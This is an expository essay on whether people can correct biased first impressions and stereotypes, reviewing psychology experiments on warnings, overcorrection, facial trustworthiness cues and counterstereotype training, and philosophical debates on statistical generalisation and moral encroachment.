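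A large amount of contrary evidence can have little effect if a single excuse covers all of it. "She isn't a typical engineer" covers anything an engineer does that doesn't fit the stereotype, and "she's only being nice because she wants something" covers any kindness. Evidence is harder to explain away when it comes from different situations, or from several people who have no reason to agree.

Hanna's reasoning is sound if overloaded teams are as common as she thinks. It is biased if she accepts the excuse more easily because it protects her opinion. An observer usually can't tell which is happening, but one test is whether she would accept the same excuse from somebody she disliked. Kim reports that people often resist changing good opinions of those close to them and bad opinions of outsiders. They may want to protect those opinions, or they may hold them with more confidence.

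The colleague who thinks Ruth is arrogant could still change his mind immediately if he learned that she had laryngitis on the day of the planning meeting. That would explain her silence, much as the fire explained the break-ins. But he may not hear about it soon, because he has been having lunch at another table. By the time he does, he may also have noticed her short emails and closed office door, which the laryngitis doesn't explain.

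## Whether people correct the bias when they know of it

Suppose the colleague who thinks Ruth is arrogant reads about first impressions and realises that his opinion of her rests mostly on one quiet meeting. He may then try to allow for that. Psychologists use the term "correction" for adjusting a judgement to remove an influence that one believes is distorting it.

Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued in 1994 that to correct for an impression, a person has to notice its influence, want to remove it, know which way and how far it pushes their judgement, and be able to adjust by that much. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, give a similar list and add that thinking hard isn't enough, because even very thoughtful people may not realise that something is biasing them.

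People have trouble noticing the bias because an impression usually feels like an observation. If the colleague finds Ruth's two-line email curt, the email itself seems curt to him. A general warning about bias may not help him find the cause. *The Influence of Instructions to Correct for Bias on Social Judgments* (Khan, Dang and Mack, 2014) describes an experiment by Diederik Stapel and colleagues in which people rated holiday destinations and then rated the weather in Midwestern cities. When the researchers told them that the first ratings would influence the second, they adjusted. When the researchers warned them that something might bias them, without saying what, they adjusted only if they had also rated the destinations for weather, which made the influence easy to spot.

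Stapel later admitted inventing data for other papers. This one has not been retracted, but it is weak evidence on its own. Jordan Axt and colleagues similarly concluded in 2018 that people may need to know the specific source of a bias before they can reduce it. This fits research on false feedback, in which a specific explanation corrected false impressions that a general one did not.

Correcting for a stereotype also takes attention. In a study by Sczesny and Kühnen, which Khan and colleagues also describe, people with no other task rated men and women as equally competent leaders, while people who had a second task rated the men higher. The stereotype presumably influenced both groups, but only those with attention to spare could remove its effect.

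### Correcting too much

According to a passage that Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes from Wilson and Brekke's review, some warnings removed the bias, some reduced it, and some had no effect. Others made people overcorrect, so that their judgement became biased in the opposite direction. For example, people who have recently been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. If they realise that kindness was on their mind by accident, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would.

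According to Econlib, economists would be more inclined to see a mixture of overcorrection and undercorrection as evidence of human rationality, presumably because the errors can cancel out. But they cancel out only on average, so if one manager is too generous to Ruth and another is too harsh, both have still misjudged her.

Correcting a biased guess in the right direction improves it only if the correction is less than twice the size of the bias. Suppose Hanna guesses that Ruth's nervousness in the planning meeting was 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, because she thinks Ruth is shy, and the right answer is 5. If Hanna decides that her impression added one point and subtracts it, she is right. If she decides that it added three points, she ends up at 3, and her error doubles from one point to two.

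People can easily overcorrect a small bias. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, editing faces shifted the feelings people attributed to them by between 0.1 and 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. A reader who concluded that faces strongly affect such guesses, and corrected each one by a whole point, would make most of them worse.

Petty and colleagues showed that people will even correct for a bias they don't have. Students at Ohio State University read a speech arguing that final-year students should have to pass exams before graduating. In an interview, the speaker had either praised Ohio State students or compared them unfavourably with students at the rival University of Michigan. In the first experiment, with 120 students, those who received no warning agreed somewhat more with the likeable speaker. When the researchers asked students not to let their opinion of the speaker influence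 them, this difference disappeared and even slightly reversed.

The second experiment, with 56 students, varied how carefully they thought about the speech. Some students learned that the exams might start the next year, and had to memorise only one digit. The others learned that the exams were ten years away, and had to memorise seven digits. Without a warning, the distracted students were much more favourable to the exams if they liked the speaker, with an average score of 12.1 compared with 6.0. The attentive students averaged 9.0 and 8.4, so whether they liked the speaker made little difference. But the warning shifted both groups in much the same way, and the attentive students ended up more persuaded by the speaker who had insulted them. Each condition had only seven students, so these figures are rough, but the result is what we would expect from Hanna's example, because almost any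 correction is too large when the bias is close to zero.

Partway through the study, Michigan's football team beat Ohio State, which had been undefeated. The researchers separately analysed the students who took part after the match and found that the warning had no effect on them. These students also reported making less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for a strong dislike, even when asked, if they think it is justified. The colleague who thinks Ruth is arrogant may also think his dislike is justified if he believes she once snubbed him.

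Whereas those students gave their opinions on a policy, Khan and colleagues asked 130 White American women to judge a person whose intention was unclear. The women read a conversation in which Ann says that she is getting Bs and Cs, and Jim asks, in what could be a helpful or condescending way, whether she has thought of getting a tutor. Half of the women had first read a warning that an accurate judgement requires adjusting for anything that might bias it. Among the women who had not read the warning, those with more traditional views about gender rated Jim more favourably than those with egalitarian views did. Among those who had read it, the women with traditional views rated him less favourably.

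The warning didn't mention gender, so some women apparently worked out what might be biasing them. Women with traditional views did most of the adjusting. Khan and colleagues suggest that people who hold egalitarian views may not think of them as a bias. In another version of the conversation, Jim suggested that Ann change to an easier major. Women in that condition tended to judge him unfavourably, regardless of the warning or their views about gender. As in Ruth's kitchen, the behaviour was clear enough that prior opinions had little influence, so there was little to correct.

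The women rated how favourably they reacted to Jim and what traits he had. The researchers didn't ask whether he had meant to help. Since Jim was invented, neither group's ratings were right or wrong. The warning changed judgements by more than the original difference, reversing it, but the study doesn't show which judgements were fairer.

### Seeing the bias in other people

In those experiments, a researcher told people that they might be biased. Without that prompt, people mostly notice bias in others. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), found that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American. Some of them were probably right, but people in other surveys also rated themselves as less biased than their classmates in a seminar or other travellers at an airport, which can't be true of the group as a whole. In a follow-up study, people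 who had rated themselves as better than average insisted that their assessments were accurate and objective.

Pronin (2007) gives two main reasons for this blind spot, apart from a wish to think well of oneself. People look inward to judge whether they are biased, although bias tends to work outside awareness. They also believe they see things as they are, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. The colleague who thinks Ruth is arrogant may search his feelings, find no ill will towards her, and decide he is being fair. If Piet says she is friendly, the colleague may decide Piet is too fond of her to notice her arrogance.

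Children, too, report being less biased than others, according to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022). Yang, Hitti and colleagues (2025), in *Judgement and Decision Making*, report that people with a strong blind spot are more likely to ignore advice and benefit less from training against other biases. These people may be no more biased than others.

### Ten court cases and a lesson about faces

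People might correct better if they knew exactly which impression was misleading them. Jaeger, Todorov and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Can we reduce facial biases?* with ten invented cases from a small claims court, where people sue each other for modest sums and the judge rules for whichever side is more convincing. Each case had a summary of about 130 words, with evidence such as photographs of a broken speaker and a receipt for a stereo. It also had photographs of the plaintiff and the defendant, both White men, edited so that one looked trustworthy and the other untrustworthy. The researchers assigned the faces to the cases at random.

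In a first test, 325 American adults found untrustworthy-looking defendants guilty 56.7% of the time and trustworthy-looking ones 48.6% of the time. The evidence was the same, so the faces must have caused the eight-percentage-point gap.

The researchers then tried to reduce the gap by teaching people about it. Of 979 new participants, one group read about 300 words explaining that people judge character from faces very quickly, that these judgements are often wrong, and that relying on them is unfair. Another group first tried to pick out the convicted criminal in ten pairs of faces. Whatever they answered, the researchers told them they had got four out of ten right, no better than chance, and then gave them the same text. A control group read about the geography of Scotland. Everyone had to answer three questions about their text correctly before judging the cases, so the lesson can't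 have failed because people skipped it.

The lesson did change people's beliefs. Participants rated their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements such as that they can learn something about a stranger's personality just from the face. Agreement averaged 3.80 in the control group, 3.59 among those who had read the text, and 3.50 among those who had also failed at spotting criminals. The verdicts are in the first three rows of the table.

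| What participants did | Guilty verdicts, untrustworthy-looking defendant | Guilty verdicts, trustworthy-looking defendant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read about Scotland | 54.8% | 47.0% | 7.8 |
| Read about misleading faces | 58.7% | 47.4% | 11.3 |
| Tried to spot criminals, then read about misleading faces | 54.7% | 48.0% | 6.7 |
| Saw the faces with the evidence | 53.5% | 48.1% | 5.4 |
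| Gave a verdict, then saw the faces | 62.3% | 43.9% | 18.4 |
| Thought for 30 seconds, gave a verdict, then saw the faces | 60.5% | 43.7% | 16.8 |

Neither lesson changed the gap by a statistically significant amount. The increase to 11.3 points and the fall to 6.7 could both easily be chance. Participants who had learned that faces mislead were about as confident in their verdicts as the control group.

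Beliefs about faces may still matter. Across all participants, those who believed more strongly in reading character from faces also relied on faces more in their verdicts (a correlation of 0.20). But the lessons reduced this belief by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Even if the belief caused all of that correlation, a reduction of that size would lower people's reliance on faces by 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.04 standard deviations. That is far smaller than the 30% fall in the effect of faces that the researchers had planned their sample to detect. The experiment is good evidence that a page of text is not enough to correct the bias, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone stopped believing in face reading altogether.

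In the second experiment, with 975 people, the researchers changed the order of the information rather than trying to change participants' beliefs. Some participants read the case without photographs, gave a first verdict, then saw the faces and could change their minds. The researchers expected most people to keep their first verdict because that was easier. One group also had to think for at least 30 seconds before giving the first verdict.

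Participants kept about 90% of the first verdicts, but most of the changes they made brought verdicts into line with the faces. They changed 15.4% of the first verdicts that didn't match the faces, such as a guilty verdict for a trustworthy-looking man, but only 3.1% of those that did. About 51% of the first verdicts matched by chance, so out of every 100, participants changed seven or eight to match the faces and only one or two so that they no longer matched. These few changes widened the gap to more than three times its size in the control group.

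Jaeger and colleagues aren't certain why the delay backfired. They suggest that participants thought the photographs must be relevant because they were the only new information, much as people in conversation assume that a remark has a point. If so, the same could happen when an employer hides applicants' photographs until just before the final decision. Leaving the photographs out altogether would remove their influence, but a court can't easily hide a defendant, and Ruth's colleagues can't avoid seeing her.

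The gaps may be larger than in most real disputes, because every trustworthy-looking man faced an untrustworthy-looking opponent. The participants were also members of the public, not judges, and they worked from short summaries online. But Jaeger and colleagues point out that a 1991 study by Zebrowitz and McDonald found a related effect in real small claims cases, where defendants with babyish faces lost less often when the case involved an intentional act.

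### Easy to use, or hard to disbelieve

People might keep relying on faces because they think faces are informative, or because forming an impression from a face takes so little effort. *Explaining the persistent influence of facial cues in social decision-making* (Jaeger, Evans and colleagues, 2019) compared these explanations in six studies with 2,732 people and 73,182 decisions about whom to trust. Participants could use the other person's face and the money at stake.

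Participants thought the faces were a less valid guide than the money, but using the faces took less time. When the researchers added faces, participants paid less attention to the money. When they added information about the money, participants relied on the faces as much as before. When participants decided intuitively instead of reflecting, they used the money less and the faces just as much. The researchers conclude that the ease of using faces explains their influence better than belief in their validity does.

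This helps to explain why the lesson about faces failed. If the colleague has formed an impression of Ruth before he can remember what he read, knowing that such impressions are unreliable may not stop him from using it. But ease can't be the whole explanation, because the participants who saw the photographs late had already reached a verdict without them. Keeping that verdict would have been easier, so those who changed it to match the face must have thought, at least for a moment, that the face was evidence about the case. Belief probably matters too, as the correlation of 0.20 suggests, even if people would not defend the belief when asked.

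### When a face can't mean anything

People seem to do better when they can see that a face has no connection with the person behind it. In *Face-Off*, Tingley had 60 students play a trust game like the one with Swiss francs, in which the first player could send up to 50 points. Before each round, players chose one of nine computer-generated faces to represent them, and mostly chose trustworthy-looking ones. On average, senders gave about three more points for each additional point in their own rating of how trustworthy the other player's face looked, on a seven-point scale.

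Another 40 students played the same game, but everyone knew that the computer had assigned the faces at random. The link between the faces and the amounts disappeared. These students had an obvious reason to ignore the faces, so no one had to teach them about bias.

The students who saw chosen faces weren't necessarily wrong to rely on them, because the choice gave some information about the player. Compared with players who picked less trustworthy-looking faces, those who picked trustworthy-looking ones tended to return more as they received more. Tingley's students were right to ignore the faces when nobody had chosen them.

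*Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar experiment, but its participants thought the faces were based on real people. The faces were made with the same computer model of trustworthy appearance, though they were more extreme. The researchers photographed each participant, showed them a computerised version of their own face, and let them believe that the other players' faces had been made the same way. In fact, the other players didn't exist. The 15 participants sent an average of 62 virtual pounds out of 100 to the trustworthy-looking faces, 42% more than the 44 they sent to the untrustworthy-looking ones. In another experiment, 20 people could invest £5 a round and receive the proceeds of one round in cash, and the difference was 40%.

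The two teams used different faces and rules, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people can set a face aside when they know it is arbitrary, and that they find this harder when the face seems to belong to somebody. Teaching the colleague that faces mislead still leaves him with the harder task, because the face he sees is Ruth's own. He may accept that faces are usually a poor guide and still think that hers really does look haughty.

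Rezlescu and colleagues also tested whether people rely less on the other player's face when they have better information about that player, and later papers disagree about the result. Jaeger and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that information about past behaviour reduces reliance on faces, while Hong et al. (2023), in *Reducing Facial Stereotype Bias in Consequential Social Judgments*, cite it as showing no reduction.

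In the experiment, 52 people saw each player's face beside a grid of nine coloured squares that showed how much the player had returned in nine earlier rounds. They sent 67 pounds on average to players with good records and 21 to players with bad ones, but 45 to trustworthy-looking players and 42 to untrustworthy-looking ones. The influence of the face fell from about 18 pounds to about 3, or from 42% to 6%. Olivola, Funk and Todorov give the most accurate description of this in *Social attributions from faces bias human choices* (2014), where they write that people rely on faces less when they know about relevant past behaviour, but that faces can still influence them.

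The figures of 18 and 3 come from different groups of participants, and the first group had only 15 people, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Nobody had warned either group about faces. The participants with records were using better information, as Hanna did when she had four cues about Ruth instead of one, rather than correcting a bias they had noticed.

### Training with the opposite pattern

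Hong et al. tried to change the impression itself, so that people would have less to correct. They used counterstereotype training, which repeatedly shows people pairings that contradict a stereotype. Participants saw 20 faces of White men, ten edited to look trustworthy and ten to look untrustworthy. Each face came with a one-sentence description of something the man had done, and 80% of the descriptions contradicted the face. For example, an untrustworthy-looking man might volunteer at a homeless shelter, and a trustworthy-looking one might take a bribe. Participants saw each pairing three times and believed they were preparing for a memory test. A control group saw the same faces with names.

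The participants then rated photographs of 400 White men convicted of first-degree murder in Florida. Half had been sentenced to death and half to life in prison. In the control group, the men rated less trustworthy were slightly more likely to be on death row. A trustworthiness rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a drop in the chance of a death sentence from about 50% to about 48.5%. The trained participants' ratings were not reliably linked to the sentences.

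One possible reason is that the training had taught people to stop paying attention to faces. To check this, Hong et al. asked other participants to rate the men's attractiveness, which was also related to the sentences. Training didn't significantly change that relation, so it seems to have affected impressions of trustworthiness in particular.

In a second study, participants recommended a sentence for each man. The training weakened the link between their recommendations and the real sentences by roughly two-fifths. A third study, with 385 people, measured how quickly participants recognised words such as "kind" and "cruel" after briefly seeing one of the men's faces. The training removed the link between these automatic reactions and the sentences.

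In these three studies, Hong et al. measured whether participants' reactions matched what courts had decided. A weaker link could mean that the training had made people less biased or their ratings more erratic. The fourth study is easier to interpret because it used the ten court cases that Jaeger and colleagues had written. Among 197 untrained participants, an untrustworthy-looking defendant had about 1.5 times the odds of a guilty verdict. Among 198 trained participants, the odds were about 1.1 times as high, which was not reliably different from no effect.

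This is a better result than Jaeger and colleagues got by explaining the problem, but it needs to be replicated. The difference between the trained and untrained groups in the fourth study was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03), and Hong et al. hadn't preregistered any of the studies, so they hadn't committed to an analysis beforehand. All the faces belonged to White men. The participants made their judgements straight after the training, and Hong et al. don't expect the effects of such brief training to last by themselves. They cite research on racial bias in which even programmes lasting several weeks have had mixed long-term results.

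The method also works by teaching people something untrue. Untrustworthy-looking men don't do good deeds 80% of the time, and trustworthy-looking men don't usually take bribes. If the training removed the old association, it did so by teaching a false opposite one, and the two may not cancel out. Longer training might overcorrect by making people suspicious of honest-looking faces, though Hong et al. found no sign of this after 60 pairings.

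It is doubtful that this counts as people correcting their own bias, because participants believed they were memorising faces and didn't need to know they had a bias. The result fits the theory that people learn their impressions from the pairings they happen to meet, since other pairings can apparently weaken those impressions. But it is of little practical use to the colleague who has just read about first impressions, because he would have to seek out many people who look as haughty to him as Ruth does.

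### Imagining Ruth's view and asking for it

Verdicts, payments and ratings of character don't measure how well people guess what someone is thinking. A juror who stops relying on a defendant's face might still misread the defendant's motives. Hodges and Kezer tested such guesses more directly in an unpublished experiment with the films of new mothers. Telling participants to avoid stereotypes didn't make their guesses more accurate, because they had nothing better to use instead. The stereotype of new mothers is also fairly accurate, so the result may not apply to misleading stereotypes.

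People are often advised to imagine the other person's point of view. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments to test whether telling people to do this helps them understand what someone else thinks or feels. They note that very few earlier experiments had tested accuracy, and that some of those had confused accuracy with being less self-centred.

Suppose Hanna loves giving presentations and Ruth hates it. If Hanna stops assuming that Ruth is like her, her guess about how Ruth feels will improve, even if she has no idea what Ruth thinks. But if Ruth loves presentations too, the same change will make Hanna's guess worse. An experiment that included only people who differ, like Hanna and Ruth in the first case, would make it look as if Hanna understood people better, when she had only stopped projecting.

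Nautilus' *Taking Another Person's Perspective Doesn't Help You Understand Them* reports that the instruction did not improve understanding. It also says that taking someone's perspective can increase empathy and make people rely less on their own biases and on stereotypes. These findings are compatible because someone who imagines being Ruth may drop the idea that engineers are absorbed in problems, but has to replace it with another guess based on the same information.

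Eyal and colleagues argue that people need to get the other person's perspective instead of trying to imagine it. *Through a looking glass, darkly*, a review of research on how people perceive minds, similarly suggests that getting it directly is the most widely effective method. Roth's Human Library readers guessed at people's thoughts before talking to them, and several found that they had been wrong.

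Asking people what they are thinking doesn't always work. Ruth may not want to confide in a colleague who seems to dislike her, and a man accused of fraud has good reasons not to say what he intended. But when the other person is willing to answer, asking avoids most of the difficulty of correcting the bias. The colleague doesn't have to work out how much his impression has distorted his view of Ruth, or in which direction, because her answer is new evidence that doesn't depend on it.

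He has no reason to ask Ruth why she was silent if he feels sure that she found the discussion beneath her. The review adds that people trying to understand someone seem largely unable to tell whether their method works.

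## Whether it is reasonable to predict a mind from a stereotype

The colleague who thinks Ruth is arrogant has formed a poor opinion of her on thin evidence, and few people would defend him. The third observer, who knows only that she is an engineer, has a better defence. He used a true fact about her, it may have some connection with what people think in meetings, and ignoring it might seem careless. The argument behind this defence is short:

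1. Membership of a group sometimes goes with particular beliefs, wishes or feelings.
2. A rational judge uses all the relevant evidence.
3. So a rational judge sometimes uses a person's group to predict what that person is thinking.

This cautious form of the argument is hard to reject. For example, the students who guessed what new mothers were thinking did better when their guesses were typical. But "sometimes" leaves open whether the guess about Ruth is good, and most of the objections concern cases like hers.

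### Whose estimate, and which group

The first premise is about how common a thought really is in a group, but an observer has only an estimate of that. The estimate can be poor even when it feels reliable, as when people guess the views of those they disagree with. PsyPost's *People are overconfident in their ability to predict the beliefs of those outside their social circles* describes an experiment in which participants were about 75% confident in their guesses but wrong about members of another group more than 60% of the time.

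Official figures wouldn't necessarily help, because most statistics about groups concern jobs, incomes, illnesses or convictions. Someone who knows how many members of a group have a criminal record still doesn't know what one member feels while waiting for a bus. To infer that feeling from the figure, an observer has to add assumptions that the figure doesn't support.

Ruth also belongs to many groups. Suppose that 30% of engineers like to speak up in meetings, as do 45% of people who are new to a company and 75% of former actors. Ruth is all three, but these percentages don't determine how many people in all three groups like to speak up. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. We could look only at engineers who are new to their company and used to act, but there may be only a handful of them in the whole country.

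A defender of the argument can correctly reply that a figure somewhere in the middle is better than none, but a figure of about 50% would leave the third observer with almost no prediction. He was confident only because he had thought of one group, engineers, and he thought of them because the word was in the calendar invitation. He had no reason to believe that this group was the most informative one.

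### A true generalisation in the wrong place

Jessie Munton (2019) argues in *Beyond accuracy* that a belief about a group can be flawed even if the statistic in it is accurate. She distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, which is how far it carries over to unobserved cases. Anyone who believes a statistic also has some idea, usually unspoken, of the circumstances in which it would still hold, and that idea can be wrong.

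Suppose that 80% of the engineers at Piet's company say nothing in planning meetings because the manager who runs the meetings interrupts them. Piet knows the figure but has never wondered about the reason, and assumes that engineers are quiet by nature. He therefore expects engineers at a client's office to be quiet too, and expects the engineers at his own company to stay quiet after the manager retires. Both predictions will probably be wrong.

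Emerick and Hildebrand, in *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds*, extend Munton's idea to public policy. They compare inferring that the next piece of copper will expand when heated, because copper always has, with inferring that the next man to enter a room will be a third son, because every man there so far has been one. The second inference is bad unless something explains the pattern, such as a club for third sons. Emerick and Hildebrand argue that policymakers shouldn't assume that a pattern in a social group will hold in new cases until they can explain it, because such patterns depend heavily on circumstances and because people change their behaviour in response to how others classify them.

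Their main example is racial profiling. Suppose that 5% of people in each of two neighbourhoods carry illegal drugs, and the police search 2,000 people in one and 500 in the other. They will find about 100 carriers in the first and 25 in the second, and anyone who compares only the totals will think drug carrying is four times as common in the first. If the police then move more officers there, the next totals will seem to confirm this. A stereotype about minds can gain support in a similar way. If managers think engineers have nothing to say and stop asking them, engineers will say less, which will seem to confirm the managers' view.

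Requiring an explanation seems too strict for everyday guesses. After a few months in a new office, someone can reasonably expect people to be irritable on Monday mornings without knowing why. But requiring an explanation makes sense when a prediction will affect the treatment of many people, or when the observer wants to apply it in a new place.

All of this is consistent with the premise that a rational judge uses all the relevant evidence. The reason for a pattern is relevant evidence, so Piet's mistake was using too little. Munton's later argument in *Lost in (Modal) Space* (2023) is more of a challenge to the premise. She points out that fitting beliefs closely to the evidence helps a person learn how things are, but can make it harder to learn how they could be. A manager who accurately expects silence from engineers may never find out what they would say if someone else chaired the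 meeting. Munton thinks this can sometimes justify neglecting a base rate, which is how common something is in a group. But a curious manager could keep the accurate belief and still call on an engineer, so the argument works best for people whose expectations have stopped them from being curious.

### A true belief that distorts other evidence

Katherine Puddifoot argues in *Stereotyping* that a stereotype's accuracy is only one of many factors that determine whether applying it makes an accurate judgement more likely. Even an accurate stereotype can affect which details someone notices, how they interpret ambiguous behaviour, and what they remember later.

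Suppose that 60% of the engineers at Ruth's company dislike presenting, and that Hanna knows this. Ruth then makes three vague remarks about an upcoming talk, each as likely from someone who dislikes presenting as from someone who enjoys it. Hanna should still think there is a 60% chance that Ruth dislikes it. But if the stereotype makes each remark sound twice as likely to come from a reluctant person, Hanna's estimate will rise to 75% after the first remark, 86% after the second and 92% after the third. A colleague who didn't know the figure, started at 50% and recognized that the remarks were uninformative would stay at 50%, which is closer to the correct estimate of 60%.

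It is uncertain how often people distort evidence this much, since attempts to replicate Darley and Gross's experiment with the schoolgirl have largely failed, but Puddifoot's argument only needs it to happen sometimes. She also accepts that a false stereotype can occasionally make a judgement more accurate, as it did when Hanna had only one weak cue about Ruth. In *Replies to contributors*, a response to critics of her book on the subject, Puddifoot (2025) defends a view she calls evaluative dispositionalism. Roughly, on this view, we assess a stereotype by whether it fits the facts and by how it disposes the person who holds it to treat other evidence.

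An ideal judge could take in every fact without letting it distort her reading of the next, so the second premise still holds for her. People who know they are not ideal may judge better by keeping some true information from themselves, as teachers do when they mark exams without looking at the names.

### Whether a belief can wrong somebody

An American judge once mistook the Black lawyer Bryan Stevenson for the defendant. Stevenson says the harm of such presumptions builds up over a lifetime of being suspected, watched and doubted. The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* adds that this harm exists whether the judge relied on a crude stereotype or on accurate figures about who appears in court.

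Rima Basu, Sarah Moss and other philosophers argue that moral considerations like these affect whether a belief is justified, a view they call moral encroachment. *Social group moral encroachment* (2024) defines it as the view that two beliefs with the same content and the same evidence can differ in whether they count as knowledge or justified belief because of some moral consideration. For example, believing that a stranger is a thief might need much more evidence than believing that he likes tea.

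On one account described in an outline by Philosophie.ch (2022), statistics can justify a degree of confidence but not an outright belief, though they may be enough when little is at stake morally. Another account in the outline holds that because people have a right to be judged on their own merits, an observer has to take seriously the possibility that this person is an exception, which a statistic can't rule out, however high the percentage.

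Basu and Mark Schroeder go further, holding that a belief can itself wrong a person, as Johnson King and Babic explain in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*. In Basu and Schroeder's best-known example, a man who has been sober for eight months comes home from a reception where someone spilled wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it and believes he has been drinking. He feels she owes him an apology, even if she says nothing and treats him no differently.

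The usual reply is that moral encroachment confuses the stakes of acting on a belief with the strength of the evidence for it. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that Ruth dislikes presenting, it is 60% likely whether a mistake would lose her a cup of coffee or a promotion. The stakes only change whether 60% is enough to act on. On this view, the wife's belief was painful but reasonable, and she would have wronged her husband only by accusing him without asking.

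The reply is convincing about degrees of confidence but less so about outright belief, because someone who believes a thing outright usually stops checking it, and that is close to a decision. The judge in Stevenson's case behaved as though he knew he was looking at the defendant, not as though he thought it 60% likely. If he had kept the matter open, he could have asked Stevenson who he was.

Marley (2023), in *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?*, objects that moral encroachment, at least in Moss's version, would rule out too much knowledge. A toy designer tests a toy repeatedly and finds only a harmless trace of a toxic chemical. If she were wrong, children could suffer, so on Moss's account, as Marley reads it, she can't know that the toy is safe. But she could know that wooden decking is safe after the same tests, which seems odd.

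Marley instead objects to the evidence. Suppose a shopkeeper has two suspects for a theft, a young Black man and a young White man, and knows only a statistic that young Black men are 70% more likely to shoplift. Marley argues that such figures about marginalised groups are probably unreliable because biased processes produced them. This is a good reason to distrust many real statistics, but it doesn't apply when the figure is reliable.

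Even then, the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If one of the two men did it and nothing else distinguishes them, odds of 1.7 to 1 mean a 63% probability that the Black man is the thief. A shopkeeper who accused him on that basis would be accusing an innocent man more than a third of the time. A 63% probability isn't enough to justify an accusation, even if moral considerations don't raise the standard of evidence.

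### Gendler's dilemma

Gendler's *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (2011) begins with a CIA handbook's warning to intelligence analysts not to ignore base rates. She then applies that advice to people who live in a society divided by race and reject its stereotypes. If they don't take in how race correlates with jobs or arrests, they lack information that would sometimes improve their judgements. If they do, the associations come to mind when they meet people, and they have to spend effort suppressing them. She concludes that living in such a society seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

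Puddifoot (2019) discusses this conflict in health care, where it can be acute. A doctor who ignores that sickle cell disease is much more common among people with African ancestry may diagnose it too late. But if she has learned to think about race whenever she sees a Black patient, other associations may also come to mind, and she may underestimate his pain.

Several philosophers think people can escape the dilemma. Madva, in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, argues that knowing a stereotype differs from being influenced by it. People need the knowledge, because someone who had never heard that engineers are supposed to be cold wouldn't recognise that a colleague was treating Ruth unfairly because of that stereotype. The knowledge is a problem only when it influences them at the wrong moment. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* makes a similar point about memory.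 People store many associations that don't come to mind on a given occasion, and they can arrange their surroundings so that the harmful ones aren't triggered. An employer does something like this by reading a sample of work before meeting the applicant.

Johnson King and Babic answer Gendler differently. They argue that a person judging others can rationally care more about avoiding one kind of error than another, and that morality can help decide which. If it is worse to wrongly think someone guilty than to wrongly think them innocent, she may start with a lower estimate of guilt and ask for more evidence before raising it. This helps when she knows little, but when the statistics are plentiful and clear, her starting point matters less and the conflict that worried Gendler returns.

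One of the harms Gendler describes now looks smaller. She relied on research suggesting that suppressing an association temporarily uses up a person's mental resources. In a study published in 2016, 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment of that kind and found almost no effect.

### Jonathan, Elizabeth and the operating theatre

Gendler's dilemma depends on associations staying active in people who reject them. Cao and Banaji (2016) tested this in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*. Participants read that one of Jonathan and Elizabeth was a doctor and the other a nurse. Most said the two were equally likely to be the doctor.

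The same participants then took an Implicit Association Test, in which people sort names and words as quickly as they can using two keys. Someone who sorts faster when "doctor" shares a key with "Jonathan" than with "Elizabeth" presumably associates Jonathan more strongly with the job. On this test, most participants linked Jonathan with "doctor".

Next, the researchers told some participants that Jonathan was the doctor and others that Elizabeth was, and tested everyone again. When asked directly, participants gave the right answer in both cases. The table gives the average scores on the association test. A negative score means participants linked the man with the job that people more often associate with men, and a positive score means they linked the woman with it.

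| Names and jobs | Before the facts | After learning that the man has the job | After learning that the woman has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan and Elizabeth, doctor and nurse | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.20 |
| Richard and Jennifer, scientist and artist | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.05 |
| Lapper (a man) and Affina (a woman), doctor and nurse | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.16 |

Participants who had just learned that Elizabeth was the doctor still associated Jonathan with the job, though their scores moved from −0.43 to −0.20. Part of that change was only practice, because scores tend to shrink when people repeat the test. Participants who had learned something irrelevant about holidays went from −0.43 to −0.30. In a fourth experiment, with 1,417 people, both names were male (Matthew and Benjamin), and the scores matched the facts whichever man was the scientist. This suggests that the gender stereotype caused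 the resistance in the other three experiments.

Cao and Banaji call these associations implicit beliefs, a term that may be too strong. A participant who is slow to pair Elizabeth with "doctor" still knows that Elizabeth is the doctor, and would presumably ask her and not Jonathan for a diagnosis. The experiments show that an association can persist after people learn a fact that makes it irrelevant. They don't show how often the association then leads people to a wrong conclusion, and they concern jobs, which are easier to state than thoughts.

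In *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgements via base rate intrusion*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2017) studied deliberate judgements, using tasks in which the group's base rate made no difference to the right answer, so that accuracy and fairness required the same judgement. The base rates influenced people anyway. This should worry a defender of the argument, because using all the relevant evidence also means no longer using evidence that has become irrelevant.

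### Criticising a judgement and making it

In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (2018), Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji told participants that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked which of them was more likely to be a doctor. Nurses also perform some minor surgery, such as removing skin cancers, so if most doctors are men and most nurses are women, the man is statistically more likely to be a doctor. Of 199 participants, 93% said that the two were equally likely.

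Participants then read about a person who had said that the man was more likely to be the doctor. They rated the statement low on fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, with an average of 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. In another study, participants received 30 cents and could share it with someone who had said this. They gave 4 cents on average, compared with 10 cents to someone who had said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be the doctor.

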